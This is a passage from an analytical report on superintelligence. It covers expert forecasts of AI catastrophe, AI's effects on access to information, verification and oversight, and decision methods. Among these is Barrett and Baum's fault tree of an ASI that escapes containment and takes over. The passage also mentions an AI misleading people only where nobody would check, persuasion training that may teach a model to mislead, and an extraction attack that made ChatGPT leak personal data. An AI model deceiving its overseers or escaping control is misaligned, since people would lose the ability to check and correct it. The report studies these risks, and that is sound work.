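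Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If so, even a reliable date for superintelligence would not resolve most of that disagreement.

### How the LEAP panel rates AI's importance and its dangers

GDP leaves out much of what people mean by a changed society. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to predict where AI would fall in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society.

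| Level | Example | Experts' average probability | Superforecasters' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore thought AI was as likely to surpass electricity by 2040 as to match it. Among those who had also answered in the summer of 2025, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Forecasters in both groups now expect AI to matter more, but a level of 9 could describe either a century of progress compressed into a much shorter time or a disaster.

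The panel's next survey asked about disasters directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause one:

| By | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
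| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely: the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, the kinds of failure that Jones's weak links would make more damaging.

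The panel's 10% risk is far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but the panel considered rapid AI progress, while Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone builds a superintelligence. The panel's definition of catastrophe also counts only deaths, so it excludes a future in which AI makes every important decision instead of humans but keeps everyone alive and comfortable. Bostrom could still call that future a catastrophe.

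## What superintelligence would do to access to information

People can respond to the changes superintelligence brings only if they can find out what is happening and check whether what they learn is true. Information access is people's ability to find, obtain, understand and check information. Suppose a patient wants to ask an ASI whether a new treatment would help her. The ASI may be unable to answer because nobody has run the trial. If it can answer, she may lack the money or permission to use it. The company that runs the system decides which studies it relies on and which treatments it mentions. If she shows the answer to her doctor, the doctor may be unable to tell whether it is right. ASI could improve one of these conditions while making another worse, so each needs its own assessment.

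### What can be known

Lin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Musings About the Future of Search* that the best way to get a question answered is to talk to an expert. Experts don't have time to talk to everyone, and writing made up for this, but readers can't ask a page follow-up questions. AI could let people have that conversation again. For example, someone repairing damaged stucco could send a photograph and get instructions suited to her tools and skill, instead of watching a general video.

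*Information Farming* (Azzopardi and Roegiest, 2026) compares the change to the invention of agriculture. People used to forage for facts across many websites, but now they can "grow" the document they want by prompting an AI and then "weed" out its errors. However, users who haven't read the sources may not know enough to spot those errors.

Current AI systems already answer many hard questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, up from 65.6% for the previous version. AI can also make existing information easier to understand. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (Orchard and Lodoen, 2026) describes a tool that simplified court opinions and helped people without legal training follow the main points of a ruling.

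Orchard and Lodoen worry, though, that people who receive finished answers will get mostly popular or generic information and lose practice at judging sources. Their paper is conceptual and has no new data on whether this happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions may ignore an AI discovery if it is as unsettling as the theory of evolution once was.

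ASI could also reveal things people want to keep private. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and after about a hundred repetitions it printed a real person's contact details. An ASI might not need to have memorized such details, because it could infer a lot about people from their purchases, movements and messages. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better surveillance to help authoritarian governments find dissenters, although it could also help the police find terrorists.

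With ASI, loss of privacy may come sooner than many of the scientific benefits. Answering the patient's question may take a long trial, but much of the data about her private life already exists, so an ASI could start drawing conclusions from it immediately.

### Who may ask

Only paying customers can use the strongest current models, and some versions are not for sale to the public. Developers pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The table gives prices per million tokens the model reads and per million it writes.

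| Model | Who can use it | Price to read / write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organizations that Anthropic has vetted | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying subscribers and developers | $8 / $40 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Paying subscribers, except on the cheapest plan, and developers | $10 / $50 |

AI Toolbox lists a $100-a-month Claude plan that includes Fable for up to half of the weekly usage limit. Anthropic requires people on the cheaper Pro plan to buy extra credits or upgrade to use Fable, except during launch offers. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's $20 plan includes Astra but its free and $8 plans do not.

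Far more people can afford to ask the best model a question than to have it investigate one thoroughly. If Fable reads a report of 10,000 tokens and writes an answer of 2,000, the developer pays 16 cents, half for the reading and half for the writing. At the rates that Quartz (2026) gives for Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026, the same answer would have cost 50 cents. But if an AI works on a problem for days, reading 20 million tokens and writing 2 million, the bill at Fable's prices is $240.

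Access depends on permission as well as money. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, and that Mythos is for vetted cybersecurity and life-science teams. Governments can also cut off access. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier versions of both models. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations after the US government approved.

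MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it an open question who will be able to ask a superintelligence for advice. It could be the leaders of AI companies, influential people in one country, or everyone. If only a small group has access, others may be unable to hold it to account. A superintelligence could give its users better strategic advice than a team of elite human strategists, find loopholes in rules and predict what rivals will do. A group with that advantage could use it to stop anyone else from getting the same help.

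Unequal access does the most harm where people compete. Good medical advice is just as useful to a patient if everyone else has it too, but advice on winning a lawsuit, an election or a war is most useful to someone whose opponent doesn't have it. A dangerous imbalance of power could therefore remain even if a government gave every citizen an excellent AI doctor.

Access also doesn't guarantee use. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available models. Leaders may also ignore AI advice they dislike, as they often do with advice from human experts.

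The falling price of AI models is weak evidence that ASI would be cheap. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, which pushes prices down. The first ASI might have a single owner, who could earn more by using it to trade or design products than by selling access. Today's restrictions on access are more likely to continue with ASI than low prices are. Anthropic limits who can use Mythos because the model could help people attack computers or make weapons, and an ASI would be better at both.

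### Withholding dangerous knowledge

A company can sell a model widely while restricting some of its capabilities, as with Fable 5.2. When its safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, the question usually goes to a weaker model. Most users lose little from this. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6%, while Mythos, which lacks those safeguards, scored 75.3%. For the earlier Fable 5, Quartz reports early data showing that more than 95% of sessions were unaffected by the safeguards.

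Those averages combine people who may never trigger a safeguard, such as novelists, with people who may trigger one every day, such as virologists. Anthropic has revised its biology safeguards to flag fewer harmless questions, and researchers can apply for wider access.

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few people intend harm. Suppose users ask 10 million questions about biology, 100 of them from people planning an attack. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would stop 99 dangerous questions, miss one, and block about 100,000 innocent ones. A stricter filter might catch the one that was missed, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

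MacAskill and Moorhouse want broad access to superintelligent advice without access to particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon. This compromise would be harder to maintain with ASI, because answering one dangerous question by mistake could do more damage, and a patient attacker could split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions. An ASI might be better at noticing this pattern, and could help build defenses such as vaccines. But if more subjects become dangerous as AI improves, whoever decides which subjects are forbidden will gain considerable control over what everyone else can learn.

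### Who chooses the answer

A traditional search engine ranks pages and lets the user choose which to read. An AI summary combines several sources into one answer, so the company that runs the AI influences both which sources are used and what the answer concludes. More hopefully, an AI could read far more than a person would and point out where sources disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect users in a competitive market to prefer honest and reliable models.

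In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured what Google showed for about 12,000 English-language queries, mostly from collections of real searches. They sent Google the same queries in late 2024 and again in 2025, so any difference in the results came from changes in Google or the web rather than in users' habits. They collected 2.8 million AI and traditional search results across 243 countries.

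Google offered AI search summaries, called AI Overviews, in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by late 2025. In the United States, the share of queries that produced a summary rose from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66% worldwide. AI answers about Covid included references half the time, compared with 92% for other subjects.

AI answers were less varied than traditional results and linked less often to rarely visited websites. They also linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. To test whether a uniform writing style explained the lower variety, Aral and colleagues had a model rewrite a quarter of the results in the same style, and the difference remained. The credibility finding relies more on judgment, because the ratings came from a single organization, Media Bias/Fact Check.

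Aral and colleagues link the change on Covid to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025, but their data cannot show this. They sampled the queries months apart, so they don't know when Google made the change, and Google has not explained it. The increase for Covid queries was much larger than for health queries in general, which suggests a deliberate decision.

An ASI could choose sources much better than Google's software did in 2025, so the study's findings on quality may not apply to it, but the findings on control probably would. One company changed how it answered a sensitive question worldwide, and outsiders learned of the change only because researchers happened to have saved the earlier results. Better answers would increase this control, since fewer people would see a reason to look elsewhere.

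### The visits that publishers and Wikipedia lose

Summaries also affect the people who produce the information. Publishers argue that readers who get an answer on Google's page have no reason to visit theirs. Google replies that summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages.

The best evidence on this comes from a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Another group used Google as usual. On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked 0.38 ordinary links per search, and people who didn't clicked 0.61, so the summary cut clicks by 38%. Summaries appeared on about 42% of searches, so they removed roughly ten clicks per hundred searches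 overall.

People in the two groups searched equally often and were equally satisfied with the results. In a later account, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8% and add that the remaining visits were neither longer nor more engaged than before. The experiment covered only desktop users over two weeks, so it can't show how habits change over years.

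Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied a longer period on Wikipedia. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany or France that year. They therefore compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with the French versions. The table shows the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

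| Articles | December 2023–April 2024 | May–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Traffic fell in every language, so AI Overviews cannot explain the whole English decline. English Wikipedia articles kept 84.3% of their earlier traffic and German ones 89.2%. English traffic therefore fell about 5.5% relative to German (84.3/89.2 = 0.945), and it fell 4.8% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month.

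This is much smaller than 38%, but most visits in the Wikipedia data did not involve a summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Aral and colleagues found summaries on 42% of queries in late 2024. If those searches account for the whole loss, each lost about

$$\frac{5.45\%}{0.40 \times 0.42} \approx 32\%$$

of its clicks. The calculation is rough, partly because a few other countries also had summaries by then, but it suggests that the two studies are broadly consistent. Agarwal and Sen point out that the Wikipedia comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as an event that affected English readers more than Germans.

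Commercial publishers also report losses. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers' visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 fell by a median of 10% from the year before, though the survey had no comparison group. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, however, mention a study in which comments on Reddit, which AI Overviews often cite, increased after people were exposed to the summaries.

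Publishers have no easy way to respond to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Those that blocked the crawlers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). Some large publishers sell licenses instead. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth $250 million over five years, but a small newspaper or a blogger could hardly negotiate a license with every AI company.

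With an ASI, people would probably click through to sources even less, because its answers would give them fewer reasons to read anything else. Whether that reduces what people can know depends on who gathers new facts. An ASI could write a better encyclopedia than Wikipedia from existing sources, but a person or machine would still have to attend council meetings and persuade frightened witnesses to talk. If publishers can no longer pay for that work and AI companies do not replace them, an ASI would have fewer new facts to draw on.

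### Persuasion

Whoever chooses the answers a superintelligence gives could also use them to change people's minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of "super-persuasion", in which anyone can recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and marketers to defend a falsehood. They also warn that people could become so wary of clever arguments that they reject good ones.

Large randomized experiments have found that conversations with AI models change people's political views, but only to a limited extent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than increasing the model's size or tailoring its arguments to the individual. Where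 these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested conversations between voters and AI models about the 2024 US presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him.

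Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that people changed their minds mostly because of the facts the model cited.

The small effect of model size is some evidence that persuasive power doesn't automatically grow with intelligence, but it is weak evidence about ASI, which could find methods that none of the tested models used and could talk to the same person for years. The experiments also paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas outside a study a person can stop listening, unless the same system also answers their medical questions and manages their work. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is more worrying, because developers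 who reward a model for changing minds may also be training it to mislead.

### Who can check the answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It takes a while to work out by hand which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. If all of an ASI's answers were this easy to check, people could use them safely without understanding how it found them.

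Most important advice from an ASI would be hard to check, even after the outcome is known. Suppose the ASI recommends a treatment and the patient is alive five years later. She can't tell whether another treatment would have worked better. Her doctor could confirm that every statement in the recommendation was true and still not notice that the ASI had left out the best option, unless the doctor already knew about it. The further the ASI's ability exceeds the doctor's, the more options it could leave out unnoticed, whether by mistake or on purpose.

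People already miss errors in AI answers that they could catch by opening the source. Aral and colleagues cite a case in which Google's AI wrongly told users that women who had had an abortion faced higher risks of infection and bleeding. The study it referred to had found those higher risks in women who had not had one. A 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a traditional search result in only 8% of visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits without one.

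A 2025 audit of language models' medical answers found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for one of the best systems, about 30% of individual claims had no support. In two randomized experiments, people who searched with a language model finished in half the time and were about as accurate as other searchers when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Another large experiment found that adding references made people trust AI answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

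The error rates are for models from 2024 and 2025, and an ASI would presumably make far fewer factual mistakes. However, overreliance is likely to get worse, because people will check a system less often if it is usually right. A rare but serious mistake could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

#### Track records and AI checkers

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust through a long record of correct forecasts and of answers that people can verify. Statistics can put a limit on such a record. If an AI gets $n$ randomly chosen questions right and none wrong, its true error rate $p$ is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the value that satisfies

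$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 correct answers, the upper limit on an AI's error rate is about 1%. But this applies only to the kinds of questions people tested, and they can only test questions whose answers they can check. The AI might be less reliable on other questions, or might mislead people only where it expected nobody to find out.

A second AI could check the first. If each misses 10% of serious errors and they fail independently, together they miss 1%. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss exactly the same errors, in which case the second check adds nothing. Using models from different companies would help, although models that learned from similar data may still miss some of the same errors.

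#### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematics has a better solution in the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. People can rely on a checked proof without understanding it or trusting the AI that wrote it. They do need to trust the checker, which is much simpler than the AI, and to make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they care about.

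That last step still takes human judgment, as the outside force in OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof showed. The same difficulty arises with software. A proof that a drug pump's program never exceeds the maximum dose its designers specified does not show that this dose is safe.

To use a proof checker, people must state the claim in exact symbols. They can do this for an equation or a computer program, but nobody knows how to do it for "this treaty will keep the peace" or "this school will suit your daughter". An ASI could formalize parts of such questions, for example by proving that its calculations followed from its assumptions, but people would still have to decide whether the assumptions fit the world. Proof checkers will therefore work very well for checking an ASI's claims, but only for a small share of what people want to know.

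#### Review that falls behind

Even when people can check a claim, they may not have time. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal peer review, began to limit each submitter to two papers a month, and in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". With the same total working time, they would have had about half as long for each paper.

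The limit did not reduce the total number of submissions. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. A cap on each person can't control the total when so many people submit. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that number. The limit also applies equally to a researcher with three important results in a month and one with three trivial ones.

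arXiv's moderators only screen papers, so the figures do not show that more false results are getting through. They do show how quickly production can outgrow a process that depends on people's time. An ASI could write papers much faster still. It could also help to review them, but then readers would depend on AI for both the claim and the check.

### Indicators to measure

Researchers can measure each part of information access now and repeat the measurement as AI improves. The table gives a recent value where one exists.

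| Question | Indicator | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| What can be known? | Time that non-experts need to reach a correct answer with AI, compared with ordinary search | About half, in two randomized experiments |
| Who may ask? | Price of a standard task on the strongest public model | 16 cents to read 10,000 tokens and write 2,000 (November 2026) |
| Who may ask? | Time between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release | No regular public figures |
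| Who chooses the answer? | Share of a fixed set of queries that produce an AI summary | 67% in the United States (2025) |
| Who chooses the answer? | Clicks on ordinary links per search, with and without a summary | 0.38 and 0.61 (early 2026) |
| Who can check it? | Share of an AI's claims that its cited sources support | About 70% for one of the best systems in a medical audit (2025) |
| Who can check it? | New papers per hour of reviewers' time | No regular public figures |

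## How to assess the impact without knowing the date or the form

Indicators can show how access to information is changing, but people still have to decide how to respond. Suppose a public body is deciding whether to fund an independent archive now or wait until it knows more about superintelligence. The archive would hold dated copies of research papers, court rulings, official statistics and news reports, so that people could check an AI's answers against records that no AI company controls. Several methods could help the body choose, including scenario analysis, which needs no probabilities, and expected value calculations, which need a probability for every outcome.

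### Scenario analysis

A scenario is a consistent story about how the future might go. Planners start from the decision they face and pick out the few uncertainties that would affect it most. They combine the possible outcomes into a handful of stories and ask what they would wish they had done earlier in each one. They then look for early signs that one of the stories is coming true.

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, identifies three uncertainties that suit this purpose: whether today's methods can reach AGI, how fast AI improves after that, and how fast the economy adopts it. Combining them produces scenarios that are easy to miss when forecasting only a date. For example, AI might improve very quickly inside the companies developing it while the rest of the economy barely changes. Outsiders would then have little evidence of how capable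 it was, and the public body might keep waiting because nothing seemed to be happening.

Some important scenarios do not involve superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* considers one in which AI becomes cheaper but no more capable. If the computing cost of a task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford a project as large as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Forging a convincing set of old records would presumably be cheap too, so the archive could be useful even if ASI never arrived.

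Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Scenario analysis also can't show how much to spend on preparing for each scenario, because that depends partly on how likely each one is.

### Forecasts conditional on a scenario

Forecasters can quantify the impact by estimating an outcome separately for each scenario, as economists did when Karger and colleagues asked them about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This separates disagreement about which scenario will happen from disagreement about what would follow. It requires scenarios defined clearly enough that people can later agree on which one occurred. Even then, they can score only the forecasts for that scenario.

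Forecasts that depend on a policy can also mislead readers about the policy's effect. Suppose governments would pause AI development only after a serious accident. Forecasters should then give a higher chance of catastrophe with a pause than without one, even if pausing makes everyone safer, because a pause would mean that an accident had already happened. One remedy is to ask forecasters what would happen if a coin toss decided whether to pause.

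### What current practice lacks

RAND describes the tools for forecasting AGI as immature in a review that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked. According to the review, the field mainly lacks forecasts of AGI whose outcomes are known, benchmarks that developers cannot quickly master or game, continuous information about what models can do, and independent checks of influential forecasting models.

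The last gap, a lack of independent checking, may be the easiest to close. One person or team usually builds each model, and outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Such errors do occur, as the AI Futures Project found in its own early model. Independence is a problem for benchmarks too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score.

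Official assessments also take too long. The International AI Safety Report was meant to appear once a year, but it needed two updates in late 2025 because AI had changed so much. The RAND review is limited in another way, because it mostly assumes that investment and progress will continue and does not develop a scenario in which they stall.

### Fault trees

A fault tree works backward from a bad outcome to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an ASI that takes control of the world and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

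1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI that can start this process.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting ASI gains enough power to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give the ASI safe goals.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the ASI from acting on its unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so preventing any one of them prevents this kind of catastrophe. Lower in the tree, OR gates join alternatives. For example, people could fail to give the ASI safe goals because nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the programmers make a mistake or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum also mark where people could intervene, such as by having review boards stop risky projects or using other AIs to prevent an ASI from gaining power.

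They did not assign any probabilities. Anyone who does must estimate each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiply:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

If every $p$ is 50%, the result is 1.6%. If every $p$ is 80%, it is 26%, about 17 times as high. A long chain can therefore make a danger look small when each estimate is only somewhat too low. People often make their estimates too low by treating the conditions as independent. A company that is careless about containment is probably careless about goals too, so if it fails at containment, it is more likely to fail at goals.

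The type of gate, AND or OR, can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose two safety measures each have a 20% chance of failing, independently of each other. If either measure is enough to keep people safe, the chance of disaster is 4%. If safety requires both, it is 36%. Barrett and Baum did not know which case applies to some measures for making an ASI's goals safe, so they labeled those gates "AND/OR?".

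A fault tree also leaves out whatever its designers did not think of or chose to exclude. This one covers only AI that improves itself and seizes control, so it omits terrorists who use AI to make a weapon. In the model, Barrett and Baum also assume that losing control to an ASI is not a catastrophe in itself. Any decision about whether to build ASI would also have to consider good outcomes, and most of the tree could be adapted to study them.

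The public body could draw a much smaller tree. In it, people can no longer check an AI's claim against the original record if the original disappears and nobody has a copy they can trust. The archive would address the second condition.

### Should the public body fund the archive now?

All numbers in this example are invented, and values are in millions of dollars. The body can build the archive now for 100 or wait five years, when better technology will have cut the cost to 60. "Early" means superintelligence arrives during those five years, "late" means it arrives afterward, and "none" means it never arrives.

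An archive built now is worth 500 if ASI comes early, when people urgently need trustworthy records. It is worth 220 if ASI comes late, because people have more time to find other ways to check AI, and 40 if ASI never comes. If the body waits and ASI comes early, the body has to build the archive in a hurry, and the archive is worth only 100 because by then it is hard to tell genuine records from altered ones. If the body waits and ASI comes late, the archive is just as good and costs less. If ASI never comes, the body that waited doesn't build one.

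| Value minus cost | Early | Late | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund now | 400 | 120 | −60 |
| Wait | 40 | 160 | 0 |

#### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one adviser gives the three cases probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Funding the archive now is then worth

$$0.4 \times 400 + 0.4 \times 120 + 0.2 \times (-60) = 196$$

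and waiting is worth 80. A second adviser gives probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40%, which make funding now worth 62 and waiting worth 90. The advisers agree about every value in the table but recommend opposite choices.

The body can avoid choosing between the advisers by calculating the probability at which the two options are equal. Funding now gains 360 in the early case. It loses 40 in the late case and 60 if there is no superintelligence. If $p$ is the probability of early arrival and $c$ is the average loss in the other cases, the options break even when

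$$360p = c(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{c}{360+c}$$

This gives 10% if $c$ is 40 and 14% if $c$ is 60. The body therefore doesn't need to know whether late arrival is more likely than no arrival. It should fund the archive now if it thinks the chance of early arrival is above 14%, and wait if it thinks the chance is below 10%.

#### Regret and robust choices

Regret is how much less a choice delivers than the best choice would have delivered in the same future. If the body funds the archive now, its largest regret is 60, which occurs if superintelligence never comes. If it waits, its largest regret is 360, which occurs if superintelligence comes early. A body that wanted to make its largest regret as small as possible would fund the archive now.

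This rule needs no probabilities, but as a result one far-fetched future with a huge loss can determine the answer.

In robust decision-making, analysts look for an option that does tolerably well across many futures. They test each option in all the futures they can describe, often thousands of them in a computer model. They then find the conditions under which the leading option does badly, try to improve it, and test it again.

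In this case, they might notice that storing everything is the expensive part of the archive, but the urgent need is to be able to prove later which records are genuine. The body could spend 10 now on digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each document that stop matching if anyone changes the text. It could collect the documents later for 60. Suppose this plan is worth 350 after costs in the early case, 150 in the late case and −10 if there is no superintelligence.

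| | Expected value, first adviser | Expected value, second adviser | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund now | 196 | 62 | 60 |
| Wait | 80 | 90 | 360 |
| Fingerprints now, documents later | 198 | 96 | 50 |

The fingerprints come first on all three measures, although they are not the best choice in any single future. But they can't restore a document that has disappeared. If losses reduced the early value from 350 to 340, funding the full archive now would be slightly better under the first adviser's probabilities and equally good on regret. The body should therefore find out which records are likely to disappear and store those now.

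The same approach suits larger decisions. RAND's review recommends that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. These would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or in an unfamiliar form. Strict safety rules that make sense only if transformative AI arrives soon should come with a plan for reconsidering them.

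### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Readers could object, with some justification, that a figure such as 196 looks like a measurement but is a collection of guesses. If an archive built now is worth 250 in the early case instead of 500, the break-even probability rises from 10–14% to 27–35%, and many people who would fund the archive under the original figures would then prefer to wait.

But an assessment without numbers still relies on guesses. Someone who says that superintelligence is "too unlikely to justify the cost" has also compared a probability with a benefit, but nobody else can check the comparison. The calculation shows that the value in the early case matters much more than the choice between late and never, so the body knows what to study next. Barrett and Baum make a similar argument about their fault tree. They think great uncertainty is a reason to quantify carefully, not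 a reason to avoid quantifying.

The body can reduce the danger by publishing break-even probabilities and ranges instead of a single score. It should also ask people who disagree with it to fill in the table themselves.

### Can a tiny chance of vast harm decide everything?

Suppose someone claims that the archive has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, and values preventing extinction at $1 quintillion (10<sup>18</sup> dollars). The expected benefit is $1 billion, or 1,000 in the units of the table, far more than any other entry. If the chance is one in a trillion, the benefit is only 1. Nobody has evidence to distinguish these two probabilities, so the decision would depend entirely on a number that the person made up.

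RAND's review warns that people can cite a catastrophic risk to defend almost any level of spending on safety. Money spent on one precaution is not available for others, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors or prevent useful research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that people never tried to make.

Requiring an explanation of how a choice would change the outcome is better than ignoring probabilities below some cutoff. Any cutoff is arbitrary, and someone could divide a serious risk into many small ones that each fall below it. Stories in which the choice does harm should meet the same requirement. For example, an archive could also help a hostile ASI by giving it an organized collection of dangerous research. If the favorable and harmful stories are both pure speculation, there is no reason to count only the favorable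 one.

This objection is much weaker when the probabilities are not tiny. The median LEAP expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030 if it progressed rapidly. The estimate may be badly wrong, but people routinely insure against risks of that size.

### Indicators that trigger action

If the body decides to wait, it should also decide what would make it stop waiting. It needs an indicator, a threshold, a planned response and someone responsible for carrying it out.

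The threshold must allow for the time the response takes. Suppose the archive takes a year to build, and the body wants it finished before AI can complete eight-week software projects alone. Kokotajlo estimates that the length of project AI can handle doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold in a year, so the body would have to start building when AI could handle one-week projects.

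RAND's review is cautious about triggers that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to remain difficult for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people will argue about their significance when AI reaches them. But a company that waits until then to decide how to respond will be under pressure from competitors to continue. A compromise is to make a short delay automatic and leave the longer response to human judgment.

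Different responses also need different indicators. The review recommends basing security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can adjust support for workers in response to changes in jobs and wages, provided they have already set up the programs to deliver it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on prediction

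In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. As Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it, companies would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed on November 30, argues more broadly for limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. It adds that OpenAI's essay does not name an outside body to verify compliance.

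Developers can measure loss before they finish a model, and it does not depend on a list of tasks that AI might soon master. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers loss a much better indicator than computing power alone, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right one.

In Anthropic's reply of December 4, Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. The table shows some of his figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

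| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
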